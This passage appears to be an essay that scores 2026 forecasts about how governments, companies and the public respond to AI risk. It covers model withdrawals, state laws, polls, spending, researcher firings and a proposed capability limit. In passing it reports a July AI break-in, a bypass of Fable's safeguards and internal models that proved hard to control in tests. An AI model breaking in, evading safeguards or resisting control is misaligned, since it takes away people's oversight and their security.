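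The Trump administration changed course in 2026. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that it alarmed security officials and financial regulators. In early June Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. But after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw both models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after strengthening the safeguards. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

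The episode is good evidence for Schubert's claim that governments are stronger than Hobbhahn thought. An administration that disliked regulation forced a leading company to withdraw its best products for nearly three weeks, before any disaster had happened. But it used a power designed for exports, without clear rules, so people who expected hasty regulation could fairly cite the episode too. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

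Trump's public statements changed from month to month:

- On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026).
- On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI led by the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026).
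- In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026).
- On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

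The president is paying attention, having moved from "hoax" to a task force in three weeks. It is much harder to predict what the administration would do in an emergency, and companies planning for the next few years can't rely on any of these statements.

State laws have been steadier. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the first two laws in the table, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the third.

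| State | In force | Main duties of the largest AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

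These laws have begun to affect companies. In May OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework explaining how it would comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. The laws mostly require companies to say what they are doing and report what goes wrong, but let them decide what level of safety is enough. A fine of $1 million is very small for a developer with annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold for New York's law. Illinois's audits may be the most useful part, because they would give outsiders regular access without waiting for a company to offer it.

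### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans were uneasy about AI before the July incident and still are. The Center for AI Safety cites a survey published in June in which 63% thought the technology was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked a similar question in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Our World in Data compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

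| Poll | What it asked American adults | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survey published in June 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% said it was |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% were somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% said too fast and 8% said too slowly |

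If the June and October polls are comparable, public opinion changed by about one percentage point over an eventful summer. The break-in seems to have affected legislators and AI companies much more than the public, most of whom already thought AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll, majorities of both parties held this view.

These figures show that people are paying attention to AI, but they don't measure how much people care. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very frightened with people who are only somewhat concerned, and somebody can be concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely. The pollsters also didn't ask whether AI would affect people's votes. Americans are also gloomier about AI than people in many other countries. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people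 in Europe and North America were more nervous.

When people do act, they may be responding to concerns other than AI risk. On 18 July, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, Americans in 42 states held 142 protests against data centres. Many people who live near planned sites worry about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. New York's governor has since paused construction of large new data centres in the state for a year. Such measures might slow AI a little, but builders can go to another state. A quieter data centre that used less water would also satisfy some of the protesters without making AI any safer.

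### The building continues

By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). This total overstates the money going into AI, because it includes some unrelated items and leases of up to 30 years. Annual figures are easier to interpret. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), an increase of up to about 80% in the same year that their own industry called for ways to slow AI development.

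Companies signed many of these contracts before the summer, so the spending doesn't prove that they ignored what happened. A company might also want more computers and still agree to use them cautiously. But firms would be unlikely to borrow and build on this scale if they expected governments to impose a long halt, so the people with the most money at stake seem to expect the response to stay mild.

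Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

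The report is hard to weigh without numbers, because "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. But it shows that concern inside the companies continued after the July letter. It also suggests that danger may be growing where the public can't see it, which weakens Barnett's case for optimism.

Outsiders therefore rely on employees to tell them what is happening, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made that harder. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety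 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence, and a company does need to protect some secrets. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the next warning may come later or not at all, even though OpenAI had let METR investigate the July break-in a few months earlier.

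### A proposal for limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The companies would raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

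Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model has a perplexity of eight, its predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. A lower number means better predictions, so the companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their safeguards were ready.

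Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because this can make a model much better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while building a more dangerous system. OpenAI had paused its reinforcement learning in August.

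The exchange should encourage people who thought rival companies would never discuss limits. An agreed measure would give the companies a known threshold, which helped players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments cooperate, though it wouldn't show how capable an AI system must be to become dangerous. A bad measure could be worse than none if it reassured everyone while the danger grew. By 5 December the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit, and a deal between two of them would still leave out Meta, Google and every developer in China.

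### Scoring the predictions

The table compares predictions from each side with events up to 5 December 2026. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities or said exactly what would prove them wrong, so the verdicts are partly a matter of judgement. Hobbhahn's story is also set mostly in the 2030s, when incidents might be so common that people do stop noticing them.

Predictions about whether the public and its leaders would notice the risks of AI are the easiest to check, and the evidence supports the people who expected them to notice. Whether the action taken is adequate depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, which cannot be judged from events so far.

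| Who predicted it | Prediction | What it concerns | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | The public forgets serious AI incidents within days | Attention | Contradicted | The July break-in was still affecting the debate in October |
| Hobbhahn | Long-term risks from AI rarely reach legislators | Attention | Contradicted | Both parties sponsored bills, and three states passed laws |
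| Yudkowsky | Public worry stays embarrassing until somebody has built AGI | Attention | Contradicted | Heads of AI companies now express it openly |
| Schubert | The public worries more about AI incidents than Hobbhahn expected | Attention | Borne out | A break-in that killed nobody caused months of alarm |
| Barnett | Society does not ignore AI risk until it is too late | Attention | Borne out | Most Americans, Congress and the companies are all discussing it |
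| Many people, though Krueger disagrees | Governments do nothing until a rogue AI has killed many people | Action | Contradicted | The United States restricted Anthropic's models in June |
| Schubert | Governments can overrule AI companies despite the money involved | Action | Borne out | Anthropic had to withdraw its best models, though only for 19 days |
| Swoboda and colleagues | Companies that would not pause in 2023 show little restraint when more money is at stake | Action | Undecided | OpenAI paused twice, but briefly, while the industry's spending grew by about 80% |
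| Barnett | Before 2035 the United States requires sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models | Action | Undecided | The deadline is years away |
| Hobbhahn | Laws on AI safety achieve almost nothing | Adequate action | Undecided | Two of the three state laws have not taken effect |
| Yudkowsky | A society that handles AI badly does not improve after a fright | Adequate action | Undecided | OpenAI's first repairs failed, and its later ones are new |
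| Schubert | The official response is less misdirected than Hobbhahn expected | Adequate action | Undecided | Federal controls covered the release of models but not their internal use |
| Barnett | Governments adopt hasty and poorly designed rules | Adequate action | Undecided | The federal testing framework is still secret |
| Lewis | Rules based on fear stifle the economy | Adequate action | Undecided | No government has tried strict limits, and investment is still rising |
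| Andreessen | Large companies shape the rules to protect themselves | Adequate action | Undecided | They want to help design the limits, but nobody has adopted any |
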